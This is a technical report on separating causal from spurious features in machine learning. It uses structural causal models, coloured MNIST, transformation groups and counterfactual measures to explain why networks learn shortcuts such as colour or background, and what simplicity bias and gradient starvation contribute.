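# Separating causal from spurious features with structural causal models and group invariance

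## Background: causal models, representations and transformation groups

A neural network trained to classify images can come to rely on anything that goes with the label in its training examples, even if it has nothing to do with the task. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a small artificial data set that makes this easy to study. They took handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard grey-scale collection, and coloured them red or green. The label is "low" for the digits 0 to 4 and "high" for 5 to 9. In the training images, most high digits are red and most low ones green, and in the test images the pairing is reversed. A network can do well on the training images by using colour alone, but it then does badly on the test images. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, are among the latest to run experiments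 on this data set.

One proposed remedy uses a causal model that treats each image as the product of hidden factors. The shape of the digit is a task-relevant factor, written Zc, because the task ties it to the label. The colour is a non-task-relevant factor, written Zs. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) makes the same division for robot control, between factors that causally influence the label and those that do not. The remedy then identifies transformations of the image that alter Zs but not Zc, such as swapping red and green, and requires the network's internal summary of an image to stay the same under them. If the summary contains no colour information, predictions made from it cannot depend on colour. *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (Mouli and Ribeiro, 2021) formalises this idea with a causal model in which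 a hidden standard version of the image passes through several families of transformations, and the label depends on only some of these families.

### The coloured digits as a structural causal model

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another. Some papers call this a "structured causal model" or a "structural equation model". The equations are written with ":=" because they run in one direction only, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left.

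Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, wrote the coloured digits in this form. With slightly different letters, their equations are:

- W := N_W. This is the handwriting, a grey image from MNIST.
- Y := high(W) ⊕ N_Y. This is the label, 1 for high and 0 for low. The function high(W) is 1 if the digit is 5 or more. The sign ⊕ gives 1 if its two sides differ and 0 if they agree, so the label flips whenever N_Y is 1, which happens with probability 0.25.
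- C := Y ⊕ N_C. This is the colour, 1 for red and 0 for green. N_C is 1 with probability p, and the colour then disagrees with the label.
- X := paint(W, C). This is the coloured image, the only thing besides the label that the network receives.

Arjovsky and colleagues set p to 0.2 in one batch of training images, to 0.1 in another and to 0.9 in the test images. They flipped some of the labels so that the shape would predict the label imperfectly and, in training, less accurately than the colour. Many calculations don't require the handwritten images, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the input to two bits, one for the shape (low or high digit) and one for the colour.

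We can draw the equations as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the arrows run from W to Y, from Y to C, and from both W and C to X, with no arrow from the colour C to the label Y.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. For example, replacing the third equation with C := 1 means printing every digit in red. This intervention is written do(C = 1) to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. Suppose that low and high labels are equally common and that p is 0.2. Then 80% of the images that happen to be red have the label "high", so P(Y = 1 | C = 1) = 0.8. Printing every image in red doesn't change the share of high labels, so P(Y = 1 | do(C = 1)) = 0.5. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives the example of an espresso machine, where the barometer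 shows the pressure in the boiler but forcing its needle to zero doesn't change that pressure. Interventions of this kind require that one equation can change while the rest hold, which the survey lists as the principle of independent mechanisms. This is an assumption about the world that the algebra does not guarantee.

A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already occurred. An example is what an image of a red seven with the label "high" would have been if its colour had been different. The computation keeps that image's noise terms and changes one equation, in three steps known in the survey as abduction, action and prediction.

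1. Abduction: work out the noise. The label agrees with the digit, so N_Y = 0. The colour agrees with the label, so N_C = 0. N_W is this particular piece of handwriting.
2. Action: replace the colour equation by C := 0.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same noise. The result is the same seven, stroke for stroke, in green, and its label is still "high".

The intervention do(C = 0) alone would give green digits of every kind, in every handwriting style, while the counterfactual gives one green seven. With real photographs, nobody knows the noise terms or the equations, and the first step can at best yield a probability distribution over the noise given the image.

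### Dependence without causation

Two variables can go together although neither causes the other. One way for this to happen is a common cause. Imagine that two clerks wrote the digits, half each. The first writes high digits 80% of the time and picks up a red pen 90% of the time. The second writes low digits 80% of the time and picks up a green pen 90% of the time. Neither clerk chooses the pen with an eye to the digit. (Leave the flipped labels aside.) The share of images that are both red and high is then

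½ × 0.8 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.37,

where independence would give 0.25. Among the high digits 74% are red. Within the work of either clerk the link vanishes, and repainting a digit would not change which digit it is. The survey's own case is a doctor who gives expensive treatments to the very ill and cheap ones to the nearly healthy. Expensive treatment then goes with poor recovery even if both treatments work equally well.

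Ahuja and colleagues built a version of the coloured digits in which the label flip is the common cause of colour and label, so C := N_Y ⊕ N_C. (Because the flip now appears in two equations, it is strictly a variable of its own.) This version is subtler than the clerks example, because if low and high digits are equally common, colour and label are independent over the whole data set and are linked only once the shape is fixed. With p at 0.1, digits with a flipped label are mostly red and digits with a correct label are mostly green, whether the digit is low or high. A network that can read the shape therefore gains from also using the colour, which indicates which labels are probably wrong.

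The other way two variables can become correlated is through selection, where they jointly affect whether an example enters the data set. In another version by Ahuja and colleagues, the colour is a fair coin toss and no labels are flipped, so colour and label start out independent. The experimenters then keep an image with probability 0.9 if its colour code equals its label and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Out of 1,000 high digits, about 500 are red and 500 green before the selection, and about 450 red and 50 green ones remain afterwards. So 90% of the high digits in the data set are red, though nothing about a digit influenced its colour. Arjovsky and colleagues use selection in their thought experiment about cows and camels, where most photographs of cows show green pastures, most photographs of camels show deserts, and a network can tell the two animals apart by the landscape.

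A statistical dependence of this sort between Zs and the label, which can change from one setting to another, is a spurious correlation. In the original coloured digits, the colour equation takes the label as its input, so the colour is an effect of the label. Ahuja and colleagues reasonably count this as spurious too, since the colour still does not help determine the label. The images and labels alone cannot show whether the colour is an effect of the label. Substituting the label's equation into the colour's gives C = high(W) ⊕ N_Y ⊕ N_C, a model in which handwriting and flip are common causes of label and colour but the distribution of the data is the same. Only an intervention on the label would distinguish the two models, because it would affect the colour only in the original.

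### Environments, representations and training

An environment is a setting in which someone collects data, such as a hospital, a country or a year. Arjovsky and colleagues treat environments as interventions on one shared causal model. An admissible intervention may change anything except the expected label given its direct causes, as long as the variance of the label's noise stays within a finite range. The coloured digits have three environments, with p set to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, and all three share the same label equation.

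Behnam and Wang define an environment with less structure, as a space of inputs, a space of outputs, a probability distribution over input-output pairs, and a data set of independent draws from that distribution. This definition does not imply that two environments have anything in common, so the shared mechanism is a further assumption. Without it, we could not generalize from one environment to another. Data sets also often do not record which environment each example came from. The digits used to make MNIST, for example, came from different writers under different conditions, and the people who compiled it shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes.

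A representation is the vector that a network computes from an input and uses to make a prediction. The function φ computes this vector, so φ(x) is the representation of the image x. A second function w, often the last layer of the network, turns the vector into a prediction, so the whole predictor is f(x) = w(φ(x)). If two images have the same representation, they get the same prediction, whatever w is.

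Empirical risk minimisation is the ordinary way to train such a predictor. It pools the training examples from all environments and picks φ and w so as to minimise the average loss

(1/n) Σ ℓ(w(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n examples and the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the label. It imposes no further requirement, and in particular none that treats shape and colour differently.

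### Transformation groups

A transformation group is a set of transformations that includes the identity, which changes nothing, and an inverse for every member, which undoes it. Applying one member after another must give a member of the set. (Algebra also requires that the bracketing of a chain of transformations make no difference, which is always true of transformations.) Turning a picture grey belongs to no such group because it has no inverse, as the original colours cannot be recovered from the grey picture.

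Two groups are enough for the digits. The first has two members, the identity e and the swap s, which exchanges the red and green channels of the image. Swapping twice restores the image, so s is its own inverse. Mouli and Ribeiro use the larger group of all six permutations of the red, green and blue channels, which contains e and s as a subgroup. The second group consists of the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025) use as their recurring example in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*. Two rotations by 90 degrees make a rotation by 180, and a rotation by 270 degrees undoes a rotation by 90.

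So far a group is only a list of members and a rule for combining them. A group action ties it to the data. It assigns to each member g and each image x a new image g·x, in such a way that e·x = x and that (gh)·x = g·(h·x), so that applying the combination of g and h is the same as applying h and then g. The orbit of x is the set of all images g·x that the group can produce from x. If x is an upright red seven, its orbits are:

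- under the colour swap: {red seven, green seven};
- under the rotations: {red seven upright, red seven after a quarter turn, red seven upside down, red seven after three quarter turns}.

Every transformation has an inverse, so any image in an orbit can be transformed into any other. The orbits therefore divide the set of all images into non-overlapping classes.

A function f is invariant under the group if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and every x, so it has a single value on each orbit. The number of inked pixels is invariant under both groups. A function is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), where the group also acts on the outputs. The pair (amount of red, amount of green) is equivariant under the swap, since exchanging the colours exchanges the two amounts. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives the standard case from computer vision, where the transformations are shifts. The class of an object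 in a photograph should be invariant when the object moves, but a mask that marks the object's pixels has to move with it. A representation φ is invariant if φ(g·x) = φ(x). It is counterfactually invariant if φ would have been the same for the same image had its Zs been different. The two conditions coincide only if the group makes the same changes as the counterfactual.

None of these definitions involves the label, so knowing that a set of transformations forms a group does not tell us whether the task should ignore them. Mouli and Ribeiro point out that a half turn confuses 6 with 9, so a model that reads digits should not ignore that rotation. This confusion is harmless for the low-or-high label, because both digits are high.

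"Representation" and "group" each have two meanings in this literature. In algebra, a "group representation" assigns an invertible matrix to each member of a group, and *Geometric Deep Learning* uses "representation" in that sense; here the word always means the vector φ(x). "Group" is easier to misread. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) and *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) both define a group as a combination of a label and a spurious attribute. In that sense, the coloured digits have four groups: red high, green high, red low and green low. These are subsets of the data, with no composition or inverses, and a method for "group robustness" typically aims at good accuracy on the worst of them. This report uses "data subgroup" for such a subset and "transformation group" for the algebraic object. The colour swap moves a red seven from one data subgroup to another, so a single orbit of the transformation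 group contains members of both.

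## Splitting an input into task-relevant and non-task-relevant parts

The experimenters wrote the equations of the coloured digits themselves. Work on photographs or X-rays has to start from a general form and leave the functions open:

- X := g(Zc, Zs)
- Y := r(Zc, N_Y)

The function g combines the two hidden parts into the input, as paint(W, C) did for the digits. The function r is the task's mechanism, which stays the same across environments. Zs does not appear in the second equation, so it is associated with the label only if a common cause or the selection of the data links it to Zc or to the noise N_Y. Kaddour and colleagues call this the style and content decomposition, where the content is the set of all direct causes of the label and the style is everything else. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, call the parts invariant and spurious features instead. They also require g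 to be injective, so two different pairs (Zc, Zs) never produce the same input.

In this model, a hidden variable may affect both Zs and Zc, or both Zs and the label. It may not affect both Zc and, by a separate route, the label, because the relation between Zc and the label would then shift whenever the hidden variable did. Kaddour and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that there be no hidden confounders among the groups of variables, and say this may fail in medical imaging. However, their own diagram includes a hidden variable that affects both style and content.

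### Which way the arrows run

In the equations above, the features cause the label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of product reviews, where the label Y is the number of readers who voted a review helpful. Zc causes Y, and both Zc and Zs cause the text X. Topic might belong to Zc. Sentiment should not matter, so replacing "Great shoes!" with "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. Sentiment is spurious here because its correlation with the votes comes from another factor, such as the type of product. Product type is a common cause of both if books tend to get more positive reviews and people who buy books also flag more reviews as helpful.

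The same example shows that two parts can be too few. A very enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that really is more helpful, so sentiment also affects the votes through the text. Veitch and colleagues therefore divide the text into a part that sentiment does not influence, a part that does not influence the votes, and a part that sentiment influences and that in turn influences the votes. They call the association "purely spurious" if the rest of the text adds no information about the votes once the sentiment and the part it does not influence are known. The model with only Zc and Zs assumes that the association is purely spurious.

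The arrows can also run from the label to the features. A critic's star rating and the film's genre both shape the text of a review, so the graph has Y → Zc → X and Zs → X. Genre is spurious because the rating does not determine it, but the two may still be correlated. Fans of romantic comedies may rate all films generously, or the data may include only films with at least 100 reviews, a threshold that perhaps only excellent horror films reach. If we define the relevant part as the direct causes of the label, nothing in the text qualifies, and Kaddour and colleagues note that a predictor restricted to such causes is vacuous. It is better to call a factor task-relevant if the stable mechanism of the task links it to the label, in either direction.

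Under this wider definition, whenever the label causes the features, someone has to judge which of its effects will keep the same mechanism across environments. The label causes the colour of the original digits, just as a rating causes the wording of a review. But the equation for colour changes between environments, whereas critics presumably keep using harsh words for films they dislike.

In a third version, the environment or some other hidden variable affects both Zs and the label. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) uses X-rays from several hospitals. The hospital affects how the image looks, and if it also treats sicker patients than the others, the visual traces it leaves correlate with disease. These traces are spurious because they predict disease only while the hospitals keep their present mix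 of patients.

Kaur and colleagues distinguish four relations between a non-task-relevant attribute and the label: the label causes the attribute, the two have a common cause, selection links them, or they are independent. In their rotated digits, for example, the angle is independent of the label, so there is no spurious correlation to exploit, but a classifier can still fail on angles absent from training. The right statistical constraint on the representation depends on which of the four relations holds.

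### What task relevance is not

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveys the meaning of "spurious" in 287 papers, some of which fall into more than one category. In 44% of them, a correlation was spurious if it failed to generalise to new data, in 36% if it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% if it was harmful, and in 18% if a human would not use it. Only 12 papers, or 4%, relied on a causal definition. The causal model therefore gives a precise definition to a word that most of the field uses more loosely, and this definition conflicts with several of the looser uses.

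A factor can predict the label very well without being task-relevant. In the coloured-digit training data, for example, colour predicts the label better than shape does.

Being in the foreground does not make part of an image relevant to the task. Computer vision papers often assume that the object is relevant and the background is not. Bell and Wang criticise this assumption using an image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The image is labelled "tench", a kind of fish, and shows a person posing with a catch. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the list of possible labels includes "tench" but not "angler" or "person". Similarly, the colour of a coloured digit is in the foreground but is irrelevant to which digit it is, and the identity of the person in a portrait is prominent but irrelevant to whether the portrait is forged.

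Stability across the training environments comes closest to the causal definition but is not equivalent to it. If Arjovsky and colleagues had set p to 0.1 in both training batches, the colour would have been stable in training and still have failed at p = 0.9. Bell and Wang give an example from nature in which tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so moonlight predicts tides fairly well. Moving the water would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a developer who wants a tide forecast has no reason to discard it.

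A factor can be relevant to the task even if its frequency varies between environments. Kaur and colleagues mention a hospital that more women visit, which changes the distribution of Zc there. The model requires only that the label depend on Zc in the same way in every environment.

### Hard cases

Whether a factor is relevant depends on the task, and rotation is the simplest example. Turning a cat upside down doesn't change what animal it is, so the angle belongs to Zs when the task is to tell cats from dogs, but not when it is to tell 6 from 9. If shape and angle are separate factors, the map from factors to images is not injective for digits, because in many handwritings a 6 rotated by 180 degrees gives the same image as an upright 9. No function of the image can then recover the shape. Digit recognition therefore requires either treating the angle as relevant or restricting it to small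 tilts.

Habitat is harder to classify as task-relevant or not. Waterbirds, a data set for testing shortcuts, divides birds into water-dwelling and land-dwelling classes, and its makers assumed that the background has no bearing on the distinction. That is right if the annotator sees the bird clearly, since replacing the lake with a forest would not change the label. But species live in particular places, and in the wild habitat may be as dependable a cue as beak shape. Annotators may rely on it too. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, point out that people might use colour to help label a digit that is too blurry to read, in which case the causal graph has an arrow from colour to label. Habitat is reasonable evidence for a camera trap that will stay in one marsh, but not for photographs from zoos. Veitch and colleagues leave such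 decisions to the analyst, who knows what the predictor is for.

In a well-known case from Zech and colleagues (2018), recounted by Bell and Wang, a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals learned to find a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. The token's position differs slightly between hospitals, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others. Moving the token would not change whether a patient has pneumonia, so it is not part of the mechanism by which the disease shows in the lungs. But the token helps identify the hospital, and the hospital's base rate is evidence about a patient's risk. The token therefore improves the estimate if the task is to estimate the risk of patients at these three hospitals next month, but it is a shortcut if the task is to read lungs, and it will fail at a fourth hospital. If an auditor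 used the same pictures to find out where each was taken, the token would be relevant and the lungs would not.

Which parts of an input are relevant depends on the task, so a data set of inputs alone does not determine the split. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes the task in its formulation of the learning problem. The task component specifies what information the representation must preserve, and a second component specifies the structure of the hidden factors.

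### Sufficient and necessary features

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, avoid dividing the input in advance. They take a feature that a representation has already computed and ask what would happen to the label if someone added it to the image or removed it. Their causal model assumes that annotators label the images by looking at them, so that the pixels cause the label and nothing else acts on both. Let F be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and let Y(F = 1) be the label that the image would have had with the feature present. Then for a positive label:

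- The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(Y(F = 1) = 1 | F = 0, Y = 0). Among images that have neither the feature nor the label, it is the share whose label would turn positive if the feature were added. Wang and Jordan call a representation non-spurious to the degree that this is high.
- The probability of necessity is PN = P(Y(F = 0) = 0 | F = 1, Y = 1). Among images that have both, it is the share that would lose the label along with the feature. This measures how efficient the representation is, meaning how free of redundant features.
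- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is PNS = P(Y(F = 1) = 1 and Y(F = 0) = 0), the share of all images whose label would follow the feature both ways.

The three are related by PNS = P(F = 1, Y = 1) · PN + P(F = 0, Y = 0) · PS.

Their examples are a dog's face and grass. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the definitions. Suppose an annotator labels an image "dog" if it shows a dog's face or a recognisable dog's body. Of 1,000 images, 300 show a face without a recognisable body, 100 show both, 100 show only a body, and 500 show no dog. Grass appears in 450 of the 500 dog images and in 50 of the other 500.

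| | Dog's face | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if it alone predicts the label | 90% | 90% |
| PS | 1 | 0 |
| PN | 0.75 | 0 |
| PNS | 0.8 | 0 |

The face and the grass predict the label equally well, but adding or removing grass never changes it. Adding a face to any of the 500 images without a dog would make the annotator write "dog", so the face's PS is 1. Removing the face from the 400 images that have one would change the label in 300 of them, because the annotator could still recognize the dog from its body in the other 100, so its PN is 0.75. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8.

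Adding the feature "face and four legs" to an image without a dog is enough to produce the label "dog". But hiding one leg removes the feature and usually leaves the label unchanged, so the feature's probability of necessity (PN) falls. For representations with several dimensions, Wang and Jordan apply the test to each dimension while holding the others fixed. This reveals when one dimension nearly duplicates another, because changing the duplicate makes no difference while the original stays the same.

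These quantities are counterfactual, so one cannot count them in a data set. Under their causal model, Wang and Jordan prove a lower bound that needs only interventions:

PNS ≥ P(Y = 1 | do(F = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(F = 0)).

For the dog's face, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the bound is exact because adding a face never removes the label. The bound is not exact for the shape in the coloured digits. The label follows the shape in the 75% of images without a flip, so PNS is 0.75. The bound gives only 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 because the label moves the opposite way in the flipped images.

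Estimating the right-hand side from ordinary data also requires P(Y | X), which the data can constrain only in the thin region of pixel space that real images fill. Within that region, some pixels are functions of others. Adding to P(Y | X) any multiple of the difference between such a pixel and the value given by the others therefore leaves the fit to every training image unchanged. An image with an unusual combination of features may lie outside the region, where the data don't show how the label behaves.

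An advantage of the approach is that it grades features instead of sorting them into two categories, and it is meant for a single data set without environments. However, it depends heavily on the annotators. If the label causes the features, as a rating causes the text of a review, editing the text does not change the rating. Every feature of the text would then have a PS of zero and count as spurious under the definition.

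### Why the data do not determine the split

Zc and Zs are hidden, and even a noiseless image does not determine which factors should describe it. An image reduced to two bits, shape and colour, can be described just as completely by its colour and whether that colour matches the shape, because either pair can be computed from the other. Labels do not always settle the choice, as Lin and colleagues show with two processes that produce exactly the same data.

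In the first process, the shape is a fair coin toss and the label agrees with it 75% of the time. The colour then agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another of equal size. In the second process, the colour is a fair coin toss and the label agrees with it 85% of the time, while the shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. When the two environments are pooled, both processes give the same distribution. The shape agrees with the label in 75% of the examples and the colour in 85%, independently of each other given the label. Both therefore match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the examples, only the shape in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. The shape is task-relevant in the first process and the colour in the second, but no amount of pooled data can distinguish the two processes.

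Lin and colleagues then trained networks on images from both processes and tested them in an environment where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Only Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation, received the environment labels. Among the other methods, EIIL infers the environments using a first, biased model, and LfF gives extra weight to examples that such a model gets wrong.

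| Method | Test accuracy, shape relevant | Test accuracy, colour relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL has a built-in bias that happens to suit the usual benchmark, so it looks like a solution to the shortcut problem if one sees only the middle column. Environment labels break the tie, because colour's agreement with the label varies between environments in the first process, while shape's varies in the second. Lin and colleagues also prove a general version of this ambiguity for pooled data. One can construct another split that yields the same distribution of X and Y but whose "invariant" part contains some of the formerly spurious features.

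A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its hidden parts up to some harmless ambiguity. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) starts from the known result that causal graphs with hidden variables are not identifiable without further assumptions. Li and colleagues describe two standards of identifiability. The stricter requires each learned coordinate to be an invertible function of one true factor, while the weaker requires only that a block of learned coordinates be an invertible function of a block of true factors. Removing shortcuts needs only the weaker standard, with Zc as one block, because the strokes of a digit do not need to be separated from one another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the more general point that an identifiability result singles out a class of structures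 compatible with the available variation and assumptions, not a unique set of concepts present in the data.

Even identifying the type of graph usually requires outside knowledge. Kaur and colleagues show that if every attribute is observed, and all those correlated with the label are correlated for the same reason, certain independences between label, attribute and environment can be used to tell whether the correlation comes from selection, a common cause or an effect of the label. If the environment is also correlated with Zc, as in the hospital that more women visit, these tests no longer distinguish the cases, and a person has to specify which one applies.

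### How recent work assumes the split

Some recent papers state conditions under which the two parts can be recovered. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) requires the styles to differ enough between domains that two domains with the same content can be distinguished. It also requires the Jacobian of g with respect to the style (the matrix of rates at which the input changes with each style factor) to have full rank, so that every small change of style changes the input. But it does not require the statistical independence among hidden factors that several earlier results needed. Contrastive learning can also isolate the content if the augmentations alter only the style. All these conditions concern hidden factors, so a practitioner cannot check them directly on the data.

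Applied papers tend to make stronger assumptions and offer fewer proofs. In *CURVE*, Liang, Du and colleagues (2026) predict collision risk from driving scenes. They write the input as X := G(zc, zs), where zc covers geometry, motion and spatial layout and zs covers lighting, weather textures and sensor noise. They assume that zc is independent of the environment and zs is not. They concede that they cannot isolate zc perfectly because the hidden factors are not identifiable, so they look for a representation that stays stable across domains and treat high-variance relations as probably spurious. The model needs only a stable link between zc and the label, so the independence assumption is stronger than necessary. It also seems to conflict with their experiment, because the training and test data differ in road layout, which falls under zc, as well as in conditions.

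*Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives full structural equations. In them, a hidden variable U influences both Zs (identity, background) and Zc (traces of forgery), and only Zc enters the equation for the label. The paper also describes a path from U through Zs to the label, but the equations contain no such path. They instead imply a dependence between Zs and the label that runs from Zs back to U and then through Zc.

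The method depends instead on the assumption that the largest variation in the features is irrelevant to the task. In the features of CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs, 32 of the 1,024 directions account for over 75% of the variance, and Wang and colleagues take these to encode mostly identity and background. Their method learns a small subspace, subtracts it from the features, and classifies what is left. They report state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks with only 0.39 million trainable parameters. But the main training loss is the ordinary classification loss, which does not penalise keeping a background cue that predicts the training labels. The subtracted part is therefore Zs only if the assumption holds. It may hold for forged faces, but it is false for the coloured digits, where the shape of a digit varies far more than its two colours do.

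## Why correlation between the two parts produces shortcuts

A shortcut is a prediction rule that uses Zs, works on the training distribution and fails when the spurious correlation changes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated one in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. A simple network classified new pictures of this kind easily, but it did no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the pictures gave no basis for choosing between them. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

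Most spurious correlations are imperfect, so the training data contain some evidence against the shortcut. Networks still learn shortcuts from such data for two reasons. First, if Zs carries information about the label that Zc lacks, the most accurate predictor on the training distribution uses Zs. Second, the learning process can lead a network to rely on Zs even when Zc alone would predict the label perfectly.

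### The most accurate rule in training

In the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, the shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. The colour agrees with it 85% of the time in the pooled training images (90% in the first environment and 80% in the second, if they are equally large) and 10% at test. This gives the following shares:

| | Share in training | Share at test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both agree with the label | 63.75% | 7.5% |
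| Only the shape agrees | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Only the colour agrees | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Neither agrees | 3.75% | 22.5% |

The choice between shape and colour matters only when they indicate different labels. This happens in 32.5% of the training images: the shape is right in 11.25% and the colour in 21.25%. Colour is therefore right in 65% of the images where the two disagree, so the most accurate rule on the training data follows colour there. Since the two cues agree in all the other images, this is the same as always following colour. That rule scores 85% in training and 10% at test. A rule that uses only shape scores 75% in both.

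Training on only one of the environments would not help, because the best rule in both is to follow the colour when colour and shape indicate different labels. In those images, colour gives the correct label 75% of the time in the first environment and 57% in the second. At test, colour and shape indicate different labels in 70% of the images, and shape gives the correct label in 96% of those.

Networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the correct label. The lowest possible average training loss is 0.56 using shape alone, 0.42 using colour alone and 0.35 using both. At test, the predictor that was best in training has a loss of 1.38, about twice the 0.69 it would get by answering "50%" for every image.

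An irrelevant factor can affect the best predictor even if that factor is less accurate than the relevant one. Suppose the colour agreed with the label only 60% of the time in training. The best rule would always choose the label that the shape indicates, but would give it a probability of 82% when the colour indicates the same label and 67% when it does not. Reversing the colours would leave the rule's choices unchanged but make its probabilities wrong.

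In general, the first cause applies when P(Y | Zc, Zs) differs from P(Y | Zc), meaning that Zs still helps predict the label once Zc is known. In the coloured digits, Zs adds information because the colour is evidence of whether a label was flipped, while the shape is not.

The measured results are close to the calculation. Arjovsky and colleagues' network, trained by empirical risk minimisation, scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, while the same method on grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. No rule has an expected accuracy above 85% on new images from the training environments, so the first network must have memorised some of its training images. Its test score is above the 10% expected from a pure colour rule, which suggests that shape also had some influence. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports a similar run, with 91.1% in training and 23.7% at test. Removing the digits from the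 test images, which left only the colour, lowered the accuracy to 9.4%, close to the 10% for a pure colour rule.

### When the shape alone would be enough

Now suppose that nobody flips any labels, so the shape determines the label. Once the shape is known, the colour adds no information about the label, however strongly the colour and label correlate. Two examples are the digits written by the two clerks with red and green pens, and the version by Ahuja and colleagues in which selection produces the correlation. In that version's three environments, the colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, but P(Y | X) is the same in all of them. A predictor that uses the shape is right every time, in training and at test.

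The statistical argument gives no reason for a shortcut here, but networks can still take one. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, treat this as common and give the example of image backgrounds, which networks use even when the foreground object would be enough for the best possible training accuracy. The explanation has to come from how networks learn, and the three main candidates are a preference for simple features, gradient starvation and a shortage of examples.

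### A preference for simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which they could state exactly how simple each feature was. They counted the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. The simplest features need one piece, because a single threshold separates the two classes. In the more complex features, the classes alternate in bands along a line, and seven bands need six pieces.

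In one experiment, a simple feature could predict the label with 95% accuracy, and each of many complex, seven-band features could predict it with 100%. A network that maximised accuracy would use the complex features, but the trained networks scored only about 95% on new data. They scored above 98% on the training data, so they had apparently memorised most of the examples for which the simple feature predicts the wrong label. When the experimenters shuffled the simple feature between examples, accuracy dropped to 50%, and the networks were insensitive to the complex features. The training data was sufficient to learn the complex features, because when the experimenters removed the simple feature, networks of the same sizes reached 100% with the same number of examples.

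A second experiment used images with a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and swapping the photographs did not change their predictions. One of the four reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. This experiment is weaker evidence of a preference for simplicity, because the digit was also the more accurate cue.

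Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified version of their data, relies almost entirely on the simple feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that the earlier experiments used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They gave a definition and showed that networks with one hidden layer have a bias toward simple features.

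These results concern simple features, which are not necessarily spurious. Shah and colleagues hypothesise a link between the two. The link is plausible for colours, textures and backgrounds, which are often easier to detect than an object's shape. But if the task were to name a digit's colour, the same bias towards simple features would favour the relevant factor.

### Gradient starvation

In gradient starvation, a feature that a network learns early can prevent it from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the case where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

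The mechanism follows from the cross-entropy loss. Write the label as y = 1 for "high" and y = −1 for "low", and let f(x) be the network's output before its conversion into a probability, with positive values meaning "high". The loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))),

and the example's influence on the next update of the weights is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(y·f(x))).

With the coloured digits, training would proceed roughly like this:

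1. At the start, f(x) is near zero, so this factor is 0.5 for every image.
2. The network learns the colour quickly, and y·f(x) becomes large wherever the colour is right. At a value of 5, the factor is 0.0067, about one seventy-fifth of what it was.
3. The same images also show the shape, but they now contribute almost nothing to learning it.

*Gradient Starvation* proves a version of this for two features whose learning is coupled. If the stronger feature becomes even stronger, the trained network responds less to the weaker one. The proof covers very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in their weights, on tasks with two classes.

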